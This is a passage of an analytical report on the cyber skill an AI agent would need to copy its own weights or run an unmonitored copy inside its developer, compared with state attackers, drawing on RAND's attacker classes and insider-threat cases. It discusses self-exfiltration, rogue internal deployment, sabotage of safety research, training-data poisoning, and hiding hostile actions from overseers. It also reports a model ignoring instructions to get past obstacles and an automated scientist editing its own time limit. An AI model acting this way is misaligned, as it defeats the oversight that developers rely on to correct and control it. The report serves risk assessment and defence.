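# Why an AI acting inside its developer faces a different hacking bar than state attackers outside

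## What it means for an AI to act from inside its developer

Companies that build advanced AI models also use them internally. The newest model writes code, runs experiments and reviews engineers' changes, often weeks before any customer can use it. For this work it needs accounts, tools and computing time on the company's own systems. This raises the question of how good a hacker the model would have to be to do serious harm there if it acted against its developer.

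Forecasts of AI catastrophe often use state cyber units, government teams that break into well-defended foreign networks, as the benchmark for an AI's hacking ability. (The research institute RAND puts the strongest states' top-priority operations at the top of its five-level scale of attackers.) This benchmark suits an attacker who has to break in from outside. A model doing its developer's work already has some access, because the developer granted it. Whether "as good as a state cyber unit" is the right test depends on how much access the model has, which varies greatly.

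### Models at work inside the company

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. For a leading model, the file takes up several terabytes, according to the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Some models are never released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic model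 that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not plan to release. So the model with the most access to a developer's systems may well be one that nobody outside the company has tested.

Agents do much of this work. An agent is a model running in a loop: it issues a command, receives the result and picks the next command, with no person approving each step. Its permissions are what its accounts allow it to read, change or run. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with little human interaction, on tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. The model could use computing resources but could not manage access controls, so it had no authority to grant itself or anyone else new permissions. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful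 actions under review, and that its limited permissions alone could not rule any of them out.

In security, an insider is anyone or anything with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, whatever its intentions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models fit this definition, since the standard American accounts of insider risk are based on authorised access and cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". The paper is about government agencies and contractors, but its reasoning also applies to AI developers. It also claims that the risk from an AI insider is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a human one, which goes too far for the purposes of this report. A systems administrator who can grant permissions and an agent that can't are both insiders, but the agent would have to do much more to gain the same access.

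### Where the agent's commands run

It is tempting to picture an AI agent as living on one machine, with its weights beside it. Usually there is no such machine. Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways of keeping untrusted AI systems under control, sets out the normal arrangement in Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. It splits the work between three servers:

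- The inference server holds the weights and computes the model's replies. Many services in the company share it.
- The scaffold server keeps the agent's memory and runs the loop, sending text to the inference server and acting on what comes back.
- The execution server runs the agent's code and commands.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The scaffold server bundles the request with background information and sends it to the inference server, which returns a reply in a fixed format, perhaps a command to open a log file. The scaffold server can then apply a safety check, for instance by asking a weaker but more trusted model whether the command looks acceptable, and let the command through, discard it or flag it for a person. If the command passes, the execution server runs it and returns the output. The scaffold server adds that output to the agent's memory,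 and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

The computer that runs an AI agent's commands is separate from the one that generates them, and typically doesn't hold the weights. Shlegeris gives the example of a Claude agent working on his laptop. Anthropic's datacentre has full access to the weights and computes each reply, but the commands run on the laptop, which has no access to the datacentre. If the agent tried to break in from there, he writes, it would have "no advantages over any other external hacker".

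An AI agent doing research inside Anthropic would start closer to the model weights than an outside attacker would. Its execution server is presumably on the company's network, inside the outer defences, and may be allowed to query the inference server, which is a reasonable way to let the agent run experiments on language models. That permission would not let the agent read the weights. The developer can monitor the inference server, but it has much less control over a copy of the weights on a machine where the agent runs its own code.

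However, Shlegeris thinks some research needs the weights on the execution server itself, which removes the separation. Small projects also tend to run the scaffold and the agent's commands on the same machine. The company Sakana AI drew attention when its automated "AI scientist" edited its own code to give itself more time. Shlegeris points out that Sakana had set up its machine this way, so the agent could edit the code that set its time limit with almost no hacking.

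Shlegeris infers that developers keep these machines apart from the way OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR ran their tests of agents, and from the fact that separate servers are the convenient choice even for careless engineers. This is a good argument about normal practice, but it is weaker evidence than an inspection of a developer's network would be. Anthropic reports that it isolates environments of different sensitivity from one another, but also that Mythos Preview occasionally receives "relatively sensitive internal access". How close an agent is to the weights can evidently change from one task to the next.

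### Rogue deployments, external and internal

A model inside its developer could start two kinds of rogue deployment. In an earlier Redwood Research essay, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Shlegeris calls a deployment rogue if it runs without the safety measures that the developer applies to all its ordinary uses of the model. A rogue deployment is external if the weights have left the datacentre and run on hardware the developer does not control, and internal if the model runs in the developer's own datacentre.

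"Internal" and "external" describe where the copy ends up running, regardless of where the attacker began. The external kind can come about through self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to storage its developer does not control, or through theft by a person. The internal kind can come about when an agent doing AI development starts an unmonitored copy of itself, or when an employee starts one for private ends. Outside hackers who got into the company but could not get the weights out could also run a copy there and use it remotely.

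Shlegeris's definition is broad enough to include an employee who skips a safety step out of laziness. Anthropic is working to prevent such lapses, and said in August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it was building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These lapses require no hacking, so a comparison of hacking demands needs a narrower sense of rogue internal deployment: copies of a model running on the developer's own hardware without the developer's knowledge or permission.

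Anthropic's definition focuses on persistent rogue internal deployments and treats those lasting less than a few days separately. It includes both a complete copy of the model with its own chips and a program that uses privileged access to the company's inference service to send queries and get replies without the usual safeguards. The second form does not need access to the weights, so keeping an agent away from them does not by itself rule out a rogue internal deployment.

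Redwood Research's essay singles out rogue deployments because of the number of steps a catastrophe requires. Unless a model is far more capable than people, it must take a great many steps to cause one, and working safety measures have a chance to catch each step. Starting a rogue deployment takes far fewer steps and removes those measures from all the later ones, which makes the catastrophe feasible.

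The argument does not cover every way a model could cause harm. Shlegeris allows that a model might sabotage safety research, or slip a few bad examples into a successor's training data, with every safeguard still on. Anthropic lists six routes to harm. Two are self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment. The other four are general underperformance on safety research, undermining particular safety projects, planting weaknesses in code, and poisoning the training data of later models. Those four mostly abuse work that the company has asked the model to do, so a model might manage them with little ability to break into anything. The question of how much hacking skill an inside model needs therefore applies mainly to self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment.

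### The hacking bar

The hacking bar is the minimum offensive cyber skill an attacker needs to succeed, given its starting access and the target's defences. An attack succeeds when *s* ≥ *b*(*a*, *d*), where *s* is the attacker's skill, *b* is the bar, *a* is the starting access and *d* is the defences. More access can lower the bar or leave it unchanged. Better defences usually raise it, but a particular defence may raise it for one starting point and not for another.

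Suppose two people with the same modest skill try to copy the salary records on a company's server. Both can write a short script and follow technical documentation, but neither could find a new software flaw. One works in payroll and has an account that can read the records, so copying them takes a single command. The other is at home without an account and can't get past a login page that requires a physical security key. If the company then requires a second employee to approve any copy, the payroll clerk fails too, even though the clerk's skill and account haven't changed. The new rule makes no difference to the person at home, who was already blocked at the login page.

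How hard it is for a model to reach its own weights also depends on where it runs, even though its score on a hacking test would be the same in either place. An agent on an outside laptop faces the same bar as any outsider. On a research machine that already stores the weights, the same agent can reach them without breaking in, although getting them out of the developer's systems is a separate problem.

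Anthropic appears to treat access as a partial substitute for skill when it plans its defences. In April 2026 it said that its protections for model weights aimed to stop most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It excluded state attackers who can chain together previously unknown software flaws, and also "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right account is therefore outside the scope of these protections, as is a foreign intelligence service. This doesn't prove that such an engineer could steal the weights, only that Anthropic did not claim to be able to stop one.

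The hacking bar measures only offensive cyber skill. An operation can also require stealth, patience and upkeep, so an AI that faces a low bar may still be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic judged that leaking weights unnoticed would take considerable planning and knowledge of its systems, and that keeping a self-sufficient copy running afterwards was probably near or beyond what Mythos Preview could do.

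### What the comparison assumes

A model is misaligned when its goals, and so its actions, depart from what its developer intended. The comparison between inside models and outside states covers what a misaligned model would need to succeed, not how likely a model is to be misaligned.

Developers' own risk assessments draw the same distinction. Anthropic estimates separately whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, and it needs both estimates to reach an overall verdict. Delaney and colleagues use three factors from criminal investigation: means (could the model do it?), motive (is it inclined to?) and opportunity (do its permissions and the monitoring around it leave an opening?). The hacking bar leaves motive aside and describes the means a model needs, given its opportunity. A developer that widens an agent's permissions can therefore lower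 the bar without the model getting any better at hacking.

The likelihood set aside here remains uncertain. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions "very low". Axios reported that by August the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The assumption also doesn't require a model with a secret long-term plan. In its April assessment, Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals in Mythos Preview, but it did find that the model occasionally ignored instructions to work around a technical obstacle. The company thought it possible, though unlikely, that a model doing this could set up a rogue internal deployment just to get past a permissions limit. The model would need much the same access and skill for that whether it was plotting or only trying to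 finish its task.

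## What a state operation must do to break in from outside

A foreign intelligence service that wants a developer's model weights starts without the account, tools and internal network access that the developer gives its own AI agents. It has to acquire all of these, preferably undetected, before it can reach the weights, and much of the operation's labour and money goes into doing so.

### The stages of an intrusion

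Security teams often describe intrusions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It sorts the methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve. The stages below are in their usual order, though attackers repeat stages as they learn more about a network.

The attacker first finds out who works at the target, which suppliers it uses and what software it runs. Some of this reconnaissance involves reading public pages, and some involves probing the target's own systems, which the target may notice. For the largest operations, reconnaissance can occupy hundreds of analysts for months, or a smaller group for years.

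The attackers next build, buy or steal what the operation will run on, a stage MITRE calls resource development. They need servers outside their own country, because a defender would soon notice a long exchange between an American company's computer and an unknown machine in the attackers' country. The Chinese group APT1 ran about a thousand servers around the world, and by 2013 more than a hundred of them were in the United States. Custom software can take even more work. By one estimate, ten highly skilled engineers needed two to three years to write Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that comes to between 40,000 and 60,000 hours.

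Initial access is the first foothold inside the target's network. The cheap way to get one is to send a message that tricks an employee into opening a file or giving up a password. Against a careful target, the attacker may need a zero-day, a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 analysis of how attackers might steal a leading model, gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop one for the Chrome browser. But RAND points out that such prices are misleading for states, which develop these capabilities once and use them many times. An attacker starting from nothing, whether human or AI, would have to pay the full price.

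The first machine an attacker compromises often gives access to very little of value. The attacker therefore has to gain privileges, ideally those of an administrator, and move from machine to machine towards the data. MITRE calls these stages privilege escalation and lateral movement. Both often rely on tools that anyone can download, so they mainly require the attention of skilled people.

Then the attacker has to find the data, gather it and take it out. The difficulty of taking it out depends on the kind of data. RAND thinks the size of a leading model's weights makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. But someone can leak a valuable research idea behind a model in a brief conversation, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 analysis.

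The attackers must stay hidden at every stage. They can often retry a failed attempt to get in, but a single mistake deep inside the network may expose the whole operation.

Incident data from security companies gives a rough idea of how long the inside stages take. On average, attackers move from the first compromised machine to a second in about 48 minutes, first try to break into the system that manages everyone's accounts about 11 hours after getting in, and steal data after about three days. These averages include many poorly defended victims, and a state team inside a well-defended network would probably take much longer, partly by choice. Even so, three days is very short compared with the months or years a whole state campaign lasts, and most of the difference comes from preparation and patience.

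### SolarWinds, stage by stage

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Between autumn 2019 and December 2020, a group tied to the Russian state used Orion to spy on US government departments, in one of the worst espionage incidents the government has suffered.

The attackers prepared for a long time. They studied Orion's traffic closely enough to make their own resemble it. By October 2019 they were inside the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion's updates, where they tested whether they could add their own code.

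In spring 2020, SolarWinds' customers installed an update that carried the attackers' code, as they would any other update, so the attackers did not have to break into each eventual victim separately. This is a supply chain attack, in which the attacker reaches its targets through a supplier they trust, and nobody had carried one out on this scale before.

The attackers also gained privileges more easily than they would have from an ordinary employee's laptop, because the malicious update gave them privileged access to the networks where customers had installed it.

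The attackers then took emails from the departments of Homeland Security, State, Commerce and the Treasury. They also breached the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Defenders discovered the operation in December 2020, about fourteen months after the first test code. By then the attackers had probably been inside victims' networks for more than six months, and some officials feared that the attackers had left themselves a permanent way back in.

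Nobody outside the operation knows how many people it took. At a US Senate hearing after the discovery, technology executives estimated "at least a thousand" engineers. But their companies were among those breached, so they had a reason to make the attacker look formidable. A few hundred people seems a safer guess.

SolarWinds is relevant to the hacking bar mainly because the attackers spent months getting themselves into the position of a trusted supplier, which made many of the later steps easier.

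Public cases like this one are a skewed sample. RAND says most groups of this kind operate for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The best operations may be stealthier than SolarWinds, and anyone who judges state ability from known cases alone will probably underestimate it.

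### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, or OC, which combines staff, skill, money, time and what the attacker has when it starts. The figures below are RAND's upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
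| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have fewer resources but significant access) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
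| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions word for word, so the scale was still in use in 2026.

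"As good as a state cyber unit" is an ambiguous benchmark because it could mean either of the top two classes, OC4 or OC5. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the most capable states' few highest-priority operations, which have a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. An AI that matched a routine state operation could still fall far short of the best one.

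The OC4 budget also looks oddly small, since $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, barely enough for salaries in many countries. The figure makes sense only if the state has already paid for its tools and servers. RAND's examples of national spending suggest that it has. The US Department of Defense alone set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea reportedly spends between $400 million and $800 million. An AI agent working from outside without state backing would therefore need far more than $10 million worth of effort to start with the same tools and servers.

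### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, meaning individual methods that bring an attacker closer to stealing the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- Running unauthorised code (four vectors), for example by exploiting a zero-day.
- Compromising existing credentials (four), such as passwords.
- Undermining the access control system itself (four), for instance through flaws in its encryption.
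- Bypassing the main security system altogether (three), perhaps by finding a less protected copy of the data.
- AI-specific attacks (five), including flaws in machine learning software.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks (three), such as wiretaps.
- Unauthorised physical access (seven), from planted devices to military takeover.
- Supply chain attacks (three), of which SolarWinds is an example.
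- Human intelligence (five), including bribery and extortion.

For each vector, RAND gives every class of attacker a score from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. Three of the vectors show how differently the chances can rise:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
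| Direct access to zero-days at scale | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

A strong criminal group has a good chance of finding and using one unknown flaw. The state's advantage over that group is much clearer in the second row, where the attacker has a stock of flaws and can lose some and still have others to use. In the third row, the state's advantage has little to do with hacking.

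Nine vectors in RAND's published table score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. Six of the nine involve people or buildings, such as planting a job candidate, getting past physical access controls or staging an armed break-in. A model could match a state's best hackers and still be unable to use any of these six methods unless it found people to carry them out.

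The percentages are rough estimates. RAND (2024) drew them from expert workshops and interviews with 32 experts, and describes each one as a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state classes. The percentages also apply to attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, and a leading AI developer should be harder to attack.

"Success" also has a narrow meaning here. A method, tried once by one attacker, succeeds if it directly helps with stealing the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real campaign usually chains several methods. Multiplying the scores would not give the chance of a whole theft, because the attacker picks methods to suit the target, and success with one can make the next much easier.

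### Security levels to match

RAND pairs the five attacker classes with five security levels. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs (OC1), and an SL2 system can probably stop most opportunistic professionals (OC2). SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is for most standard state operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

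RAND first used the scores to assign defences to levels. If a vector scores above 1 for some class of attacker, defences against it belong at the matching level or lower. RAND then adjusted the results with its experts, partly because defences work in combination. SL3 requires two independent layers of security and SL4 requires four, since a state may have many zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at the most critical points and wants protections built into the hardware.

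A higher security level does not necessarily raise the hacking bar for a model inside the company. Datacentre guards and careful vetting of job candidates hinder a foreign intelligence service, but not a model that is already running on the company's machines.

### How the state benchmark came to be applied to AI

In 2026, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a threshold for "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that can plan and run a whole cyber campaign without human help. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on their work, such an agent must at minimum be able to carry out operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars.

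This minimum is close to OC3, which allows for ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million, and well below the 100 people and $10 million of a standard state operation. The researchers chose it because they think this is where opportunistic hacking gives way to sustained campaigns with strategic effects. Their example still involves a state. In the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people.

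The researchers were mainly thinking about attacks on other people's networks. They expect states to use these agents for spying and sabotage, and criminal groups to get hold of them later, with hospitals and regional utilities among the most exposed victims. Just Security describes an early sign of this in a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An AI coding agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of an operation against roughly thirty targets, though humans still chose to launch it. The researchers also worry that operators could lose control of a deployed agent, which might then gather computing power and resist shutdown. In all of these cases the agent has to get into systems where it has no account, so outside attackers are a reasonable benchmark.

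An earlier proposal, from 2023, modeled AI attacks on advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusion groups, usually tied to states, that carried out operations like SolarWinds. In its example, if 200 people worked on SolarWinds for eight weeks at 40 hours a week, the total would be 64,000 hours. The proposal uses 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one person, as a lower bound for an attack on a high-value target. Ten people could do that in six months, so this figure is also nearer to OC3 than to OC4.

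The proposal then works out how long an AI system would need:

*T* = *W* / (*N* × *V* × *F*)

Here *W* is the work in human hours, *N* is the number of copies running, and *V* is how many times faster than a person each copy works. *F* is the share of its actions the system can devote to the attack without its overseers noticing. With 100 copies, five times human speed and one action in a hundred going to the attack, 10,000 hours of work takes 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. Under the proposal's assumptions about training, there might be only ten copies and one hostile action in a thousand, and the same attack would take around 23 years.

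These inputs are guesses, as the proposal states. The formula also assumes that the work divides perfectly between copies, which underestimates the attack time because some steps have to wait for others. But it shows how much oversight matters. If the 100 copies ran somewhere with no oversight, *F* would be 1 and the attack would take 20 hours.

The 2023 proposal is closer to the inside case than the 2026 threshold is, because its AI system has legitimate access somewhere. In one example, a car manufacturer uses the system to manage its supply chain, and the system secretly breaks into a high-security biology laboratory. The system can work from the manufacturer's computers but has no account at the laboratory, so it must still do most of what an outside attacker would.

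For most of its analysis, the proposal assumes that the system can't copy itself out of the network where it runs, and it treats escape as a separate problem. Its main suggestion for catching an attack early is to monitor the system's long-term memory, but according to the proposal, this might not be useful if escaping took only tens of hours of work.

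## What legitimate access removes from the task, and what it leaves

Legitimate access removes some of the work an AI agent must do to reach the weights or an unmonitored copy of the model. It removes more at some stages than at others, and an agent with an account may still have much to do before it reaches either.

### The stages compared

The table follows an outside intrusion from start to finish and marks what changes for an agent that already works inside.

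| Stage | Outside attacker | Agent inside the developer | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies staff, suppliers and software, sometimes for years | Can read the code and documents its tasks require, but may know little about security beyond them | Easier |
| Resource development | Acquires servers and tools, or builds them | Has computing time and programming tools already | Mostly skipped, though a copy outside the company would still need hardware |
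| Initial access | Needs a password, a software flaw or a compromised supplier | Has an account | Skipped |
| Privilege escalation and lateral movement | Works from a low-value machine towards the important systems | Starts with some useful permissions and lacks others | Anything from much shorter to almost unchanged |
| Finding and gathering the data | Searches an unfamiliar network | May know where the weights are without being able to read them | Easier |
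| Taking the data out | Has to move terabytes past the company's monitoring | Has to move the same terabytes past the same monitoring | Remains for self-exfiltration, and does not arise for a rogue internal deployment |
| Staying hidden | Has to hide its presence as well as its actions | Has a reason to be there, but the developer can record its commands | Remains, in a different form |

Initial access is the only stage of an attack that every internal agent can skip. Most of the remaining work is exceeding the agent's permissions and avoiding detection, and the amount varies enormously between agents. An agent that can start jobs on the company's training hardware may need only one more permission to run an unapproved copy of a model. One that can only edit the public website may have to break into several systems in turn, much as an outsider would after taking over a web designer's laptop.

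Human insiders differ in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues note that Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network. He denied the city control over parts of it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, also began with access to classified information, but *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes him as exploiting that access and then expanding it to take far more.

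An AI agent that cannot read the weights or grant permissions is closer to Snowden's position, because it has to gain access its developer withheld. An agent on a research machine that already stores the weights is closer to Childs's, at least until it has to move them off the developer's systems.

Permissions also tend to grow. Martin and Mercer point out that employees often keep their old access rights when they change roles, which security teams call privilege creep. They think an AI insider could gain access by impersonating someone, hacking, or persuading a systems manager that it needs more permissions to do its work. Such persuasion takes no hacking skill, so a test of hacking ability would miss it.

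### Whether the bar is simply the developer's choice

If so much depends on permissions, a developer could apparently set the hacking bar wherever it liked by withholding them. It could give an agent an account that covers one task and expires when the task ends. A company can't easily restrict an engineer this way, because the engineer needs broad access for a varied job over several years.

This is a strong objection. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible permission to read its full weights, so the developer can let agents query the model without letting them copy the weights. An agent with only this access would not need to break in, but would have little other advantage over an outside attacker.

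Still, developers have reasons to grant more access. Martin and Mercer argue that large-scale access "goes with the territory" because organisations use AI to process far more information than people can. The US military is not an AI developer, but it has better reasons than most organisations to be careful with access, and it still expanded access quickly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that personnel build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. AI models now also run on its classified networks. Most of this happened within about six months.

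Restrictions can also fail. Martin and Mercer say access controls are "never watertight", and AI tools can create new gaps in them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might reveal restricted information to employees who aren't permitted to see it. They also expect strict separation of people and information to reduce productivity, especially at the two highest security levels. A company racing to release its next model will notice the lost productivity every day, while the incident that the separation is meant to prevent may never happen.

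So the developer sets the bar, but may lower it without noticing. A claim that a model can't hack well enough to escape is incomplete without a statement of what permissions the model is assumed to have.

### Two different attackers at OC3

In RAND's OC3 class, access makes up for a lack of people, money and expertise. The class includes a criminal group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million and no access to the target. It also includes a single insider, such as a senior member of the research team, who has much less money and expertise but can already reach sensitive resources.

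The insider can succeed with much less skill than the criminal group because the insider faces a lower hacking bar. Martin and Mercer similarly list access and competence as separate characteristics of insiders, among the main ones they identify. They add that the two aren't fully independent, because extensive access can make an insider more competent.

However, the comparison between access and skill is very rough. RAND puts the two attackers in one class because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. It doesn't claim that they are equally likely to succeed. The measures that stop them overlap only in part, so SL3, RAND's matching security level, combines the defences needed against both.

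RAND's scores for individual methods can also mislead here, because each OC3 score describes whichever attacker in the class is best at that method. The high score for finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw presumably reflects the criminal group, since a disgruntled researcher who has never hacked anything would do much worse. A single professional hacker from OC2 would easily outperform that researcher at breaking into systems, although RAND's classes are meant to be cumulative.

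A model that is a worse hacker than a crime syndicate could still be an OC3 threat to its developer, because the developer has given it access. A model that hacks as well as the syndicate and also has an agent's account would combine the syndicate's skill with an insider's access. RAND's scale has no obvious place for such a model, and a company that planned for an ordinary OC3 attacker would underestimate it.

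An AI's placement inside a company also affects which defences the company needs. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore be well protected against opportunistic hackers but have little protection against its own agents. At SL3, RAND wants fewer people to have access to the weights, several people to approve sensitive actions, and interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

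RAND expects these measures to help against outsiders too, because an outsider who takes over an employee's device can pass for an insider. It tells defenders at SL3 to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or abilities, whatever the reason. A hacker who has taken over an engineer's laptop then faces much the same inner defences as an agent with the engineer's permissions, but has had to do more work to reach them.

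### When a state recruits an insider

States can also get in by bribing, extorting or planting an employee, which some of the attack methods RAND describes involve. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who can do the most harm are those that a hostile state or organised crime group recruits and directs. If the strongest outside attackers can also have someone inside, states and insiders may not seem to be separate groups.

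The contrast between state attackers and insiders is misleading if the two are treated as alternatives. "State" describes an attacker's resources and "insider" describes its starting access, so one operation can involve both. A state with a cooperative engineer inside the developer might need little of its hacking ability, so even for states, the skill of the best cyber unit is not always the relevant bar.

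The state still has to find a suitable insider and win them over, and the person its officers approach may report them to the company's security team. A developer's own agent gets access as part of its job. Even when both attackers end up in the same position, the state has needed more effort and taken more risk to get there.

A state might also take control of the agent, which would combine the state's expertise with the agent's access. Martin and Mercer mention hidden instructions and tampered training data as ways for outsiders to subvert an organisation's AI. This threat is serious, but it differs from that of a misaligned model acting alone, which has to supply all the skill itself.

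Nuclear regulators handle this overlap by writing a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site's defences must be able to stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule lists an assault by outsiders and an internal threat separately, and requires operators to assume that the outsiders may have inside help, either as information or as active participation. An AI developer could likewise set separate requirements for a state without access, an agent with specified permissions, and a state that has recruited an employee or subverted an agent. A single requirement to withstand "state-level" attackers leaves it unclear which of these the company has planned for.

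### How much skill human insiders have needed

If access can replace skill, many human insiders should have done harm without sophisticated hacking. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), which looked at crimes in American banking and finance, found that many had. The study was carried out for the US Secret Service and the CERT Coordination Center, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 23 incidents between 1996 and 2002, involving 26 insiders (U.S. Secret Service, *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report*, 2004).

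In 20 of the 23 cases (87 per cent), the insiders used "simple, legitimate user commands". In 78 per cent, they were authorised users with active accounts. Many had little or no technical expertise, but the insiders had planned 81 per cent of the incidents in advance.

CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004) reports that 70 per cent of the cases in the study involved exploiting vulnerabilities, or trying to. If this figure and the one for simple commands refer to the same 23 cases, at least 13 cases involved both. According to the Secret Service's summary, the vulnerabilities were typically weaknesses in business rules or company policies, so an insider could exploit one without attacking any software. For example, a clerk might know that nobody checks payments below a certain amount.

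The study is old and small, and its sample probably makes insiders look less sophisticated than they are, because it covers only incidents that came to light and the insiders best able to hide are the least likely to appear in it. CU Times notes that companies may also keep quiet about insider crimes to avoid bad publicity or liability. A bank's payment system also has to let many employees move money, whereas few people at an AI developer need to copy the weights. The 87 per cent figure is good evidence that insiders can do serious harm with ordinary commands, but it does not measure the chance that an AI agent could do the same.

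Giving more people and programs legitimate access creates more opportunities to misuse it. The CERT Insider Threat Center, which built on the 2004 work, warned that increased information-sharing would expose sensitive information to more insiders.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is more recent and much closer to AI development. According to a 2024 federal indictment, Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI computing systems. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 files containing such information to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

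Ding's case at Google shows that an employee can keep taking valuable AI secrets for about a year using only the access that comes with the job. But he took documents about hardware and software, which are small files that many employees may need to read. The case doesn't show that he could have taken the weights of a leading model, which are far larger and which a careful developer keeps under tighter controls.

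### How far an AI agent resembles an employee

The evidence on human insiders is useful only if AI agents resemble them in the ways that matter. Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on protective security, and Mercer, an AI researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, think the agents often do. They find that most measures for managing staff after hiring, such as access controls and automated monitoring, have a close equivalent for AI. Checks before hiring carry over less well because a model has no employment history or criminal record, so developers have to test its behaviour instead.

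An AI agent most resembles an employee in its access and knowledge. An organisation trusts both with things of value, and both can learn how its systems work. Pistillo and colleagues note that American guidance on insiders counts a "special understanding" of an organisation as part of authorised access. A model that reviews engineers' changes all day could acquire much of this understanding, perhaps including where the weak points are. But its knowledge may be patchier than a long-serving engineer's, because it depends on what the agent has seen in its tasks and what its memory retains.

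An employee also has a body, which is a significant advantage for theft. Harold Martin, an IT specialist who worked for a defence contractor, stored classified papers and digital media at his home and in his vehicle. A model can't carry a drive away itself, and for now it has to act on physical objects through other systems or through people, though Martin and Mercer expect robots to narrow this gap. To copy its own weights out, it would normally have to send terabytes across a network, where the developer could notice or block the transfer. The lack of a body matters much less for a rogue internal deployment, because the hardware is already in place and connected.

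On the other hand, a company that employs one engineer has one engineer, while it may run many copies of a model at once. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many attempts. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

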